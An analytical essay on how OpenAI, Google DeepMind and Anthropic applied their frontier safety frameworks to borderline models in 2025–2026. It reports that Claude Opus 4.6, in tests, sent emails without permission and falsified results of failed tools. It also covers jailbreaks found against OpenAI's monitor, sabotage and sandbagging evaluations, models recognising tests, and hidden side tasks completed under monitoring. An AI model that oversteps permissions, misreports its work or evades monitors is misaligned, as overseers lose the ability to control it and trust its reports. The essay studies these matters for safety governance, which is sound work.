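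OpenAI worked out what a High model would need by studying past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to do damage at scale without being detected. It assigned one test to each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test. A model that fails any of the three probably isn't High. OpenAI calls passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" because the tests are easier than real attacks on defended targets.

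GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In the test of whole attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models scored the same on a set of professional hacking challenges.

On the third test, which measures consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts (34 problems with three attempts at each). OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based that decision on this score, the model it cleared was only slightly less consistent than the one it couldn't clear.

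There was also evidence against a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that the model was below the threshold, but it treated the model as High as a precaution.

The framework came closer to requiring this than it had in July. Because the model scored over the indicative thresholds, the advisory group's remaining listed options were to find that it was High or to investigate further. But OpenAI could have investigated further without adding safeguards, since the framework doesn't specify what happens to a release in the meantime. OpenAI had therefore applied the "cannot rule out" test in one report but had not yet made it a rule.

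OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment before a company-wide rollout of a model that is High in cybersecurity. In the same report, OpenAI said that this wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also work autonomously over long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but admitted that it lacked robust tests for it. Without proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI did not apply the requirement to its internal use, even though a lack of proof that the model was safe had led it to add safeguards against misuse by customers.

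Outside the company, the restrictions were light for most users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations and sent some risky ones to a weaker model. Any logged-in user had the advanced abilities by default, but people who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, paid subscribers got the model at once, but OpenAI held back full access through its programming interface, which would let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

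OpenAI released it knowing that people could get past part of these protections. Its testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which the company decided were not serious enough to delay the launch. Britain's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. With 200 tries at each prompt, that jailbreak succeeded at least once on 78% of prompts. If all prompts were equally hard, that would be one success in roughly 130 tries, and a user making that many might attract attention. OpenAI relied on its account-level monitoring to catch people who broke through. That may work, but it also shows that protections can meet the "sufficiently minimize" standard even when people can get past part of them.

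A month later, OpenAI extended its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

### Google's alerts

Google's framework requires an assessment and a response plan for a model that reaches the alert threshold on an early-warning test. It requires a safety case only if the model has also reached the Critical Capability Level.

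Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level in any field. On 1 August 2025, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which covers a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The Decoder reports that Google reviewed the model because of "exceptional differences" from earlier ones. This matches a promise in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* to evaluate any model that might represent an exceptional increase in capability. The review found that Deep Think might have reached the alert threshold for the first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level concerns significant help to people with few resources, much the same danger as with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.

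The next alert was in cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the alert threshold. Google therefore ran extra cyber tests on that model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of technology companies' terms and policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google kept protections active for both cyber and weapons risks.

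Google thus acted on the alert but did not treat Gemini 3.1 Pro as over the critical level. This fits the practice described in Google DeepMind (2025), which is to apply safety and security measures before models reach critical levels, as a standard part of development. Users may have been as well protected as they were at the other two companies, but Google had less to prove. When OpenAI treated a model as High, its advisory group had to find the safeguards sufficient, and Anthropic had to show that its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. For Deep Think, under version 2.0, Google could respond to an alert by installing protections without having to argue that they were good enough.

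An intermediate stage has some merit because it lets a company respond early without declaring every borderline model dangerous. If the alert comes well before the danger, a model just past the alert may need only modest protection, but version 2.0 does not specify how large that gap is.

### What doubt changed

| Model and risk | Evidence in hand | How the company resolved the doubt | What followed |
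|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology | Uplift just under the clearing line; other tests mixed | Treated it as over the threshold, under a binding rule | Classifiers, monitoring and stronger security |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | Modest gains over models already close to High | Treated it as High, by choice | Refusals, monitors and account bans |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity | Passed all three canary tests; failed an outside one | Treated it as High, under a framework that left other options open | Monitoring, identity checks for some users, delayed full programming access |
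| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cybersecurity | Reached the alert threshold | Found it below the critical level | Extra testing; protections stayed active |

In all four cases the company released the model. The closest any of them came to withholding one was the delay in API access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which affected only one way of using it. Whether a company could rule out a danger determined how much protection it added to a model it was going to sell anyway.

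This is partly how the frameworks are supposed to work. They match protections to abilities, so a model that might help a terrorist can be safe to sell if the protections are good. A company will also more readily admit that it cannot rule out a danger if it then has to add a filter rather than cancel a launch. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and to block a small amount of legitimate traffic.

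Failing to rule out a danger could still have stopped a release, but only at the next threshold up. To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that the model did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program. Anthropic said it was confident of this, but its evidence was thinner than the evidence that had failed to clear the model for ASL-2. One set of biology questions had no clear passing mark, and Anthropic counted the result only as weak evidence. The model was clearly below the rule-out bar on four of six computational tasks, but many of its answers on the other two were above it, some probably because it had found published solutions. One outside expert spent two days with the model and judged it unlikely to help specialists much. This may be enough evidence for a model far from the ASL-4 threshold, but Anthropic would need much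 better evidence to release models closer to it.

OpenAI also had to check ChatGPT agent against its own upper threshold, Critical, at which its framework called for a halt to further development. Specialists tried to design new biological weapons with the system and rated none of the attempts Critical.

Early preparation also made these decisions easier. Anthropic had begun preparing ASL-3 safeguards months before it needed them, and OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year before ChatGPT agent. Neither had to choose between delaying a launch and releasing a model without the safeguards it might need. If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic's policy would have required it to find interim measures or hold the model back. In the same situation, OpenAI's framework would not have prevented it from treating the lack of definitive evidence as a reason not to classify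 the model as High.

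## September 2025 to April 2026: safety cases for internal use and for misalignment

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took precautions mainly against customers who might misuse a model. Rules about customers do not cover a model that only a company's own staff use, or a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind extended its framework to both cases in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, and revised the new rules in version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

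### Google DeepMind's release rule

Version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before general availability. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind applied the requirement to external deployments in general, for every Critical Capability Level the model had reached. Version 3.1 makes the safety case part of a wider assessment of the remaining risk. Google DeepMind now allows an external deployment only once "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

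Both versions also explain when Google will accept a risk. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents these "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of a more detailed process. If the assessment "indicates no CCL is reached", Google deems the model acceptable for further development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities to contribute to severe harm. If the model has reached a CCL for misuse, Google must judge before external release that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 introduced its conditions with "if, for example". Version 3.1 deleted "for example", so the conditions became requirements.

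Neither provision covers a model whose test results are inconclusive. A strict reader could argue that fifty failures do not "indicate" anything until Google has shown that the tests were good enough, while a lenient reader could argue that the model is acceptable until some test indicates otherwise. Google doesn't choose between these readings, so its framework still has no default rule for a public launch.

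Version 3.1 of Google's framework allows it to skip the capability assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers, provided the governance body finds the risk acceptable "even if the model has reached" a capability level. The framework does not require Google to make that assumption before a general release.

The levels have also become harder to reach. Version 1.0 defined its first biology level by what a model could help a non-expert do. Since version 3.0, the help must also result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To show that a model has reached the level, staff must now link its ability to expected harm, which ability tests do not measure. Flynn and colleagues say the sharper definitions reserve the most rigorous treatment for the most critical threats. That is sensible if lesser threats are also covered, and version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels to cover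 them. These are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe", one for weapons and one for a model's ability to escape oversight. A model that reaches one needs an approved risk assessment before release, but no safety case.

When Google judges whether misuse risk is acceptable, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker protections. OpenAI's framework attaches conditions to a similar allowance, including a public acknowledgment, but Google's does not. Google may also depart from its recommended security level if it does what others do for similar models. It again justifies this by arguing that security is a collective-action problem.

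*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the policy research group GovAI writing in a personal capacity, considers the new version an improvement and welcomes its tracked levels and stronger security against insiders. But it objects that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability", and that Google never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Version 2.0 at least named three councils, but the new governance section in version 3.1 is a single paragraph that does not identify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

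The criticism is fair, because almost every condition in the release rule depends on what Google finds acceptable or adequate. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Version 2.0 mentioned putting deployment or development on hold after an alert, but the later versions don't. Under version 3.1, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response may include "updating the alert threshold". That is reasonable when the threshold was too sensitive, but it also allows Google to respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it.

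### Models that stay inside the company

Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because it reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. AI research is different because the developer is itself a likely user, and a model that helps build its successors could do harm without being released externally.

Version 3.0 therefore required an approved safety case before "large scale internal deployments" of any model that reached one of the AI research levels. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", and gave building security infrastructure and automating AI research as examples. The new wording fits the danger better, since a few copies of a model working on security could be more dangerous than thousands summarizing meetings. Google must now also judge which uses are high-risk.

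A model reaches the lower research level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. Google cannot observe this speedup until its researchers have used the model a good deal, so the first model to reach the level would probably do so during the internal use that the safety case is supposed to precede.

Google can partly address this problem by watching its own rate of progress for early signs as well as running tests, because it does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Signs from one model could then prompt a safety case for the next. The higher research level avoids the problem because it concerns a model's ability to replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. At both levels, Google may continue training a model before approving the safety case,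 but its security condition still applies.

### Ability first, goals second

A safety case for AI research has to address whether the model might act against its developer. Between September 2025 and April 2026, all three companies had clauses on this danger, and under each clause the company's duty depended first on what the model could do.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework took what Flynn and colleagues call an exploratory approach, based on a model's ability to reason about how to reach its goals, and version 3.0 kept it. A model reaches the first of two levels when it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches the second when Google DeepMind could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's output. The company suggested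 an automated monitor of the model's written reasoning for the first level and had no remedy yet for the second. But it called the section "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk, so no release depended on the section.

Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research and turned the first level into one of the new tracked levels. It dropped the second level, at which monitoring fails. Before external release or high-risk internal use of a model at the tracked level, Google DeepMind must judge either that safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

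The phrase "cannot rule out" makes doubt part of the definition, which is the closest Google comes to Anthropic's default rule. But the doubt must result from the model's awareness and stealth, so Google has to assess those abilities first. The GovAI review calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show whether a model meets it.

OpenAI's version 2 has the most detailed list of safeguards. OpenAI must cover each plausible known way for a misaligned model to cause severe harm with at least one of five claims:

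- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It reliably applies human values, even in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and those instructions exclude the harm.
- Human and AI overseers would detect and stop it.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

OpenAI could support the claim about values by pointing to past use with "no significant evidence" of failures, but that might only mean nobody noticed any. To support the claim about overseers, testers can train a version of the model to be hostile and count how often the monitors catch it. This test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the real model's values.

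OpenAI requires these safeguards only in limited circumstances. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs them before large-scale internal use. In February 2026, OpenAI narrowed this requirement to models that can also work autonomously for long periods. A model that is High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls. Several of the most obvious warning signs, such as deceiving overseers or sabotaging safeguards, belong to a separate list of research categories. If OpenAI finds that a model tends to undermine its safeguards, the listed "potential response" is to make the safeguards case robust to that tendency, but only if the model is also High or Critical in one of the three main categories.

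In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic said only that it would "expect" to require an affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model passed the AI research threshold. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 made the case a firm requirement for a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic must identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it has reduced them to acceptable levels, using evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and the monitoring around it. Because of the default rule, the duty also applies when Anthropic cannot show that a model is under the threshold. This is the strictest of the three clauses, but doubt about a model triggers it only if the doubt is about the model's abilities.

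If testers caught a model lying to them but its abilities were clearly below every threshold, none of these clauses would oblige the company to argue that the model is safe. The company might well retrain the model or hold it back, but the framework would not require it to do either.

There is a decent argument for this order, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is not a catastrophic risk, whatever its goals, and abilities are easier to measure than goals. But a model with bad goals is also the most likely to fail an ability test on purpose, so the finding about abilities can depend on the finding about goals. A similar problem arose with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff, working under time pressure, used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, and Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could have influenced the results.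 It dismissed the risk in this case partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, so its confidence in the ability tests rested in part on a judgment about the model's goals.

### Two models near the research threshold

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the first real tests of Anthropic's clause. Anthropic could not clear either model with its two-to-eight-hour software tasks because both were too capable, so it tested them with harder AI research tasks and asked its staff about them.

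| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research tests | Just reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule the threshold out | Exceeded most of those scores |
| Surveyed staff who thought it could replace an entry-level researcher | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Anthropic's finding | Under the threshold | Under the threshold |
| Argument about misaligned goals | Preliminary audit | Full sabotage risk report |

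Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 predicts that the model would struggle to stay coherent over several weeks and to communicate and collaborate as a junior researcher does. The 18 people surveyed were among those who used the model most for coding. Anthropic did not write a full safety case about the model's goals. It relied on the audit, which found less misbehavior than in any other recent leading model, and on a report it had already published about the older Opus 4. It promised full reports for later models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, so that it could comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

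Opus 4.6 was such a case. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs on AI chips. It made the code 427 times faster when it used an experimental scaffold (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Anthropic had set the threshold at 300 times, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. The speedup was more than double what the model achieved with the standard scaffold, so tests with that scaffold had left much of its ability unmeasured.

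Most of the automated tests were now too easy to rule anything out, and Anthropic based its finding primarily on the survey. None of the 16 respondents believed that better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They also thought it handled week-long, ambiguous tasks poorly, lacked taste in choosing simple solutions, and had trouble revising its work in light of new information.

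The survey is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold, even though people who work with it every day may know of failings that benchmarks miss, and the threshold is defined by a job at their own company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which used the same survey, and notes that one respondent never directly answered the key question. As METR describes it, that question was whether the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement within three months with modest improvements to its tools. A respondent who put the chance at 40% would therefore have helped to clear the model. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate for Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic also qualifies the result of zero out of 16 by reporting that some respondents felt the model might already be close to the threshold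 if given sufficiently powerful tools.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote "Yikes" about relying on the survey once the usual methods had stopped working. He agreed that Anthropic could release the model under its ASL-3 safeguards, but thought its system for deciding this had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the policy. Version 2.2 required an affirmative case that the threshold was "sufficiently far away", but Anthropic described the case for Opus 4.6 as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and the margin to the threshold as unclear. Anthropic could hardly show that the margin was sufficient without knowing how large it was. On a strict reading of the policy, it should have applied the default rule and treated the model as over the threshold.

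In practice this would have changed little. The ASL-3 security that the research threshold required was already in place, and Anthropic wrote the argument about misaligned goals anyway. When it published the report on 10 February 2026, shortly after the launch, Anthropic said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so depended on judgments more subjective than it would like. Meeting the requirement was a sensible way to handle this doubt, but Anthropic did so by choice, without conceding that its policy demanded it.

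Anthropic found no such solution for weapons. It also had to rule out that Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state's weapons program. In one trial, experts with PhDs used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders checked the protocols for 18 possible critical failures. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for Opus 4. The comparison is rough because the experts had three days with Opus 4.6, four with Opus 4.5 and two with Opus 4.

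Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign, but it lowered that figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. Opus 4.6 would have passed under either figure, though Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old figure. Opus 4.6 was also the first Claude model to exceed the rule-out score on all six computational biology tasks. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the weapons threshold, but wrote that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like.

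This doubt led to a promise of better tests and safeguards. The likely reason for the difference is that a default rule is harder to follow when the required protections don't already exist. Anthropic expected that treating Opus 4.6 as over the weapons threshold would require ASL-4 safeguards, which version 2.2 had not yet specified.

### What a sabotage report has to prove

In a pilot report on Opus 4 covering the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) found "a very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same conclusion. It defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. For example, a model might distort safety research so that its developer trusts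 a faulty safeguard.

The argument has four parts:

1. **Training.** Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to pursue dangerous goals consistently. Earlier models in wide use gave no sign of it, and researchers who tried to create such models found it difficult. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 rate its training tasks for anything that might reward seeking power, and none of those it managed to rate scored above 18 out of 100.
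2. **Tests.** Simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, outside testing and monitoring of early use found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. **Concealment.** The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. When told to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job, it succeeded 18% of the time with its reasoning monitored.
4. **Limits on action.** The model cannot do enough hidden reasoning or long-term planning to carry out an ambitious harmful scheme under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

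Anthropic did not consider any of the first three sufficient alone. In the terms Clymer and colleagues used in 2024, the case combines trustworthiness, inability and control arguments. The combination is more robust than an inability argument alone because it does not automatically fail when a model gets better at research.

The third part supports the second, because clean test results mean little if the model can fake them. The evidence for the third part is mixed. An 18% success rate suggests that a model with a secret goal would eventually be detected, but some of the failures may mean only that the model never finished the side task. Anthropic disregarded the results of a second test of the same kind because it had so little confidence in the test. Its automated auditing method found seven of ten weaker models with planted quirks. One of the three it missed quietly underperformed at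 research, which is among the dangers the report covers. Anthropic said the biggest challenge for its assessment was that Opus 4.6 might recognize tests and behave differently in them. It responded by using more realistic scenarios and data from actual use.

In the tests, Opus 4.6 occasionally sent emails without permission to finish a task, and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributed this behavior mostly to overeagerness and found no evidence of a hidden goal. The model was also considerably better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Anthropic wrote the report because Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5. Under version 2.2, even much worse findings would not have required one.

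METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the tests were. It pointed to minor misaligned behavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, suspected there was more, and recommended investigating more deeply whether the model could detect when it was being tested.

METR also found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no developer can offer before a model's first release.

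## February to July 2026: Anthropic turns a duty into a recommendation

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its policy. Version 2.2 had required the company to show that each new model was far enough below the thresholds, and to treat the model as over a threshold if it could not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops both requirements. Anthropic still thinks developers should have to argue that their most capable models are safe, but it now recommends this to the whole industry and promises less for itself.

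### Three columns

The new policy is built around a table that lists four thresholds, with Anthropic's own plans for each and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. This is a condensed version of the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
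| A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Make such an argument for well-funded groups too, which probably requires guarding the weights against states |
| People rely heavily on a model with access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out such sabotage |
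| Models can replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or automated research doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyze internal AI development, audit alignment, publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers users (including states), the company's own staff and the models themselves |

In all four rows of the third column, a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" against catastrophic harm. This is the strongest wording on ruling out harm in any of the three companies' frameworks. Installing a fixed list of filters, or reporting that tests found nothing, would not satisfy it. For sabotage, the argument is due as soon as the danger is plausible. At the AI research threshold, the developer must also consider whether its models have tampered with the evidence, because those models might by then be doing much of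 the analysis.

Anthropic also thinks it would probably be best for third parties, rather than developers, to decide which companies must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, compares this to the way the FDA regulates medicines, the same model Akash had proposed in 2023.

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally". It expects to meet them for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee that it will. It states no such expectation for new weapons or for AI research. For AI research, it expects only to "lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks", which it could do even if every company's practices were inadequate.

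### What still binds the company

Anthropic's firmest promise is to keep the ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. For known chemical and biological weapons, this preserves the result of the old default rule, because Anthropic keeps the protections without first having to establish that its models need them. But the promise does not help with more dangerous abilities. If the evidence about one of those is inconclusive, Anthropic has to discuss whether it believes the model has crossed the threshold, and it has no rule for which way to decide.

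Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the report gives the evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It ends with a risk-benefit determination, where Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

Staff writing an affirmative case had to reach a set conclusion or accept restrictions, but a Risk Report can reach any conclusion. Karnofsky considers this an advantage, because the report is meant to describe "the current level of risk, whatever it is", and people write more honestly when a bad finding does not automatically stop the company. He is probably right about honesty, but Anthropic sets no maximum risk and no method of weighing risks against benefits, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer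 decide, and normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Karnofsky would ideally have made these conditions somewhat less strict, but he considered outside review both high-stakes and experimental. Since version 3.2, in April, the Trust has also been able to request a review, and the reviewers need its approval.

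Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That supports Karnofsky's view that staff work harder toward an ambitious but achievable goal than toward an abstract standard they expect to miss, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

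### The full argument can come after the release

Anthropic does not have to publish a full Risk Report when it releases a new model. If it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, it must publish a shorter analysis of how the model changes the risks, usually in the system card. Under version 3.4, a Risk Report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after that date could be in public use for about seven months before a full report covers it.

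Anthropic also changed which models it compares a new one with. Version 3.0 used the models in the latest Risk Report. Version 3.4 uses every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed, including in system cards, so the baseline can rise with each release. If each new model is only a little better than the one before, Anthropic might never have to write one of the shorter analyses, even if the newest model is far more capable than the first. The next Risk Report would cover these models, but perhaps only after months of public use. OpenAI had worried about the same gradual increase when it released ChatGPT agent.

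thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that "there is no pre-deployment gate mechanism here", and that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive about every two months. The Responsible Scaling Officer does have to approve deployment decisions, but Anthropic does not specify what a model must show to be approved. A fixed schedule has one clear advantage, which is that the reports can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

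### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some circumstances, all of which depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
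- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means above the AI research threshold. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate AI research would trigger neither promise to delay.

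These promises also reverse the effect that doubt has under a rule-out standard. Anthropic must hold back only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to proceed if it cannot tell what they are doing. Anthropic expects to lack that evidence in many cases. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard to know competitors' safeguards and, to some extent, even their models' abilities. He calls both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises "pretty low".

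The first promise can also lapse before Anthropic finishes building the argument. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months, the delay will use up its lead, and the promise will end with it. thezvi points out that the list omits the situation he thinks most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. None of the promises requires a delay in that situation.

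Anthropic might then argue that its marginal risk is small. The policy sets requirements for this argument when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry. If Anthropic relies even partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and state what it did to warn the public and seek regulation.

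If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the only case in which a decision to go ahead needs consent from anyone beyond the two executives. It is a useful check, but Anthropic does not say who judges whether the role was major, or whether the approval must come before the release.

Version 2.2 had a narrower exception for competition. Williams and Freund describe the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and might lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger protections only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

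### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from every developer's models, so if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

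Karnofsky doubts that a pause would make others take notice, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a unilateral pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". He thinks pausing unilaterally could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence that anyone could define them in advance.

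A second reason is what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

A rule-out standard is meant for ambiguous cases and had worked for Opus 4 in May 2025, so ambiguity alone is a weak reason to give it up. The difficulty was persuading governments and competitors, who Anthropic had hoped would act on the evidence when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic could restrict its own model when in doubt, but it needed proof of danger to convince anyone else. Nine months after Opus 4, it still had no such proof that Karnofsky found compelling.

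The third reason is that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which wrote that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company would, within two years, reach thresholds that called for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to be ready except to pause, potentially for years, or to focus on security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

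Karnofsky also argues that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. But his account of the pressure is easy to believe, because Anthropic had just concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold, based on a case it called tenuous.

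This is a serious objection to any default rule that a company applies to itself. In 2025, admitting doubt about Opus 4 meant that Anthropic had to add some filters and do some security work. At the next level, the same admission might have stopped its business. The two obvious remedies are to soften the consequence or to let somebody else judge. Anthropic softened the consequence for itself and recommended outside judgment for the industry.

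### A broken commitment?

TIME reported that Anthropic was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Critics had good evidence that Anthropic had made such a pledge, including the promise to pause, set in bold type, in its 2023 policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another commenter, aysja, argues that many people saw the promise to pause as the main safety reason for the policy and made career decisions based on it.

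Anthropic's staff gave different answers. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise, but pointed out that it had always had the right to revise the policy, and asked readers to judge the changes on their merits. He was surprised at how few critics could say exactly who had promised what. Evan Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He replied that they had been clear, and that he had not claimed they would never change. His case for such policies had depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

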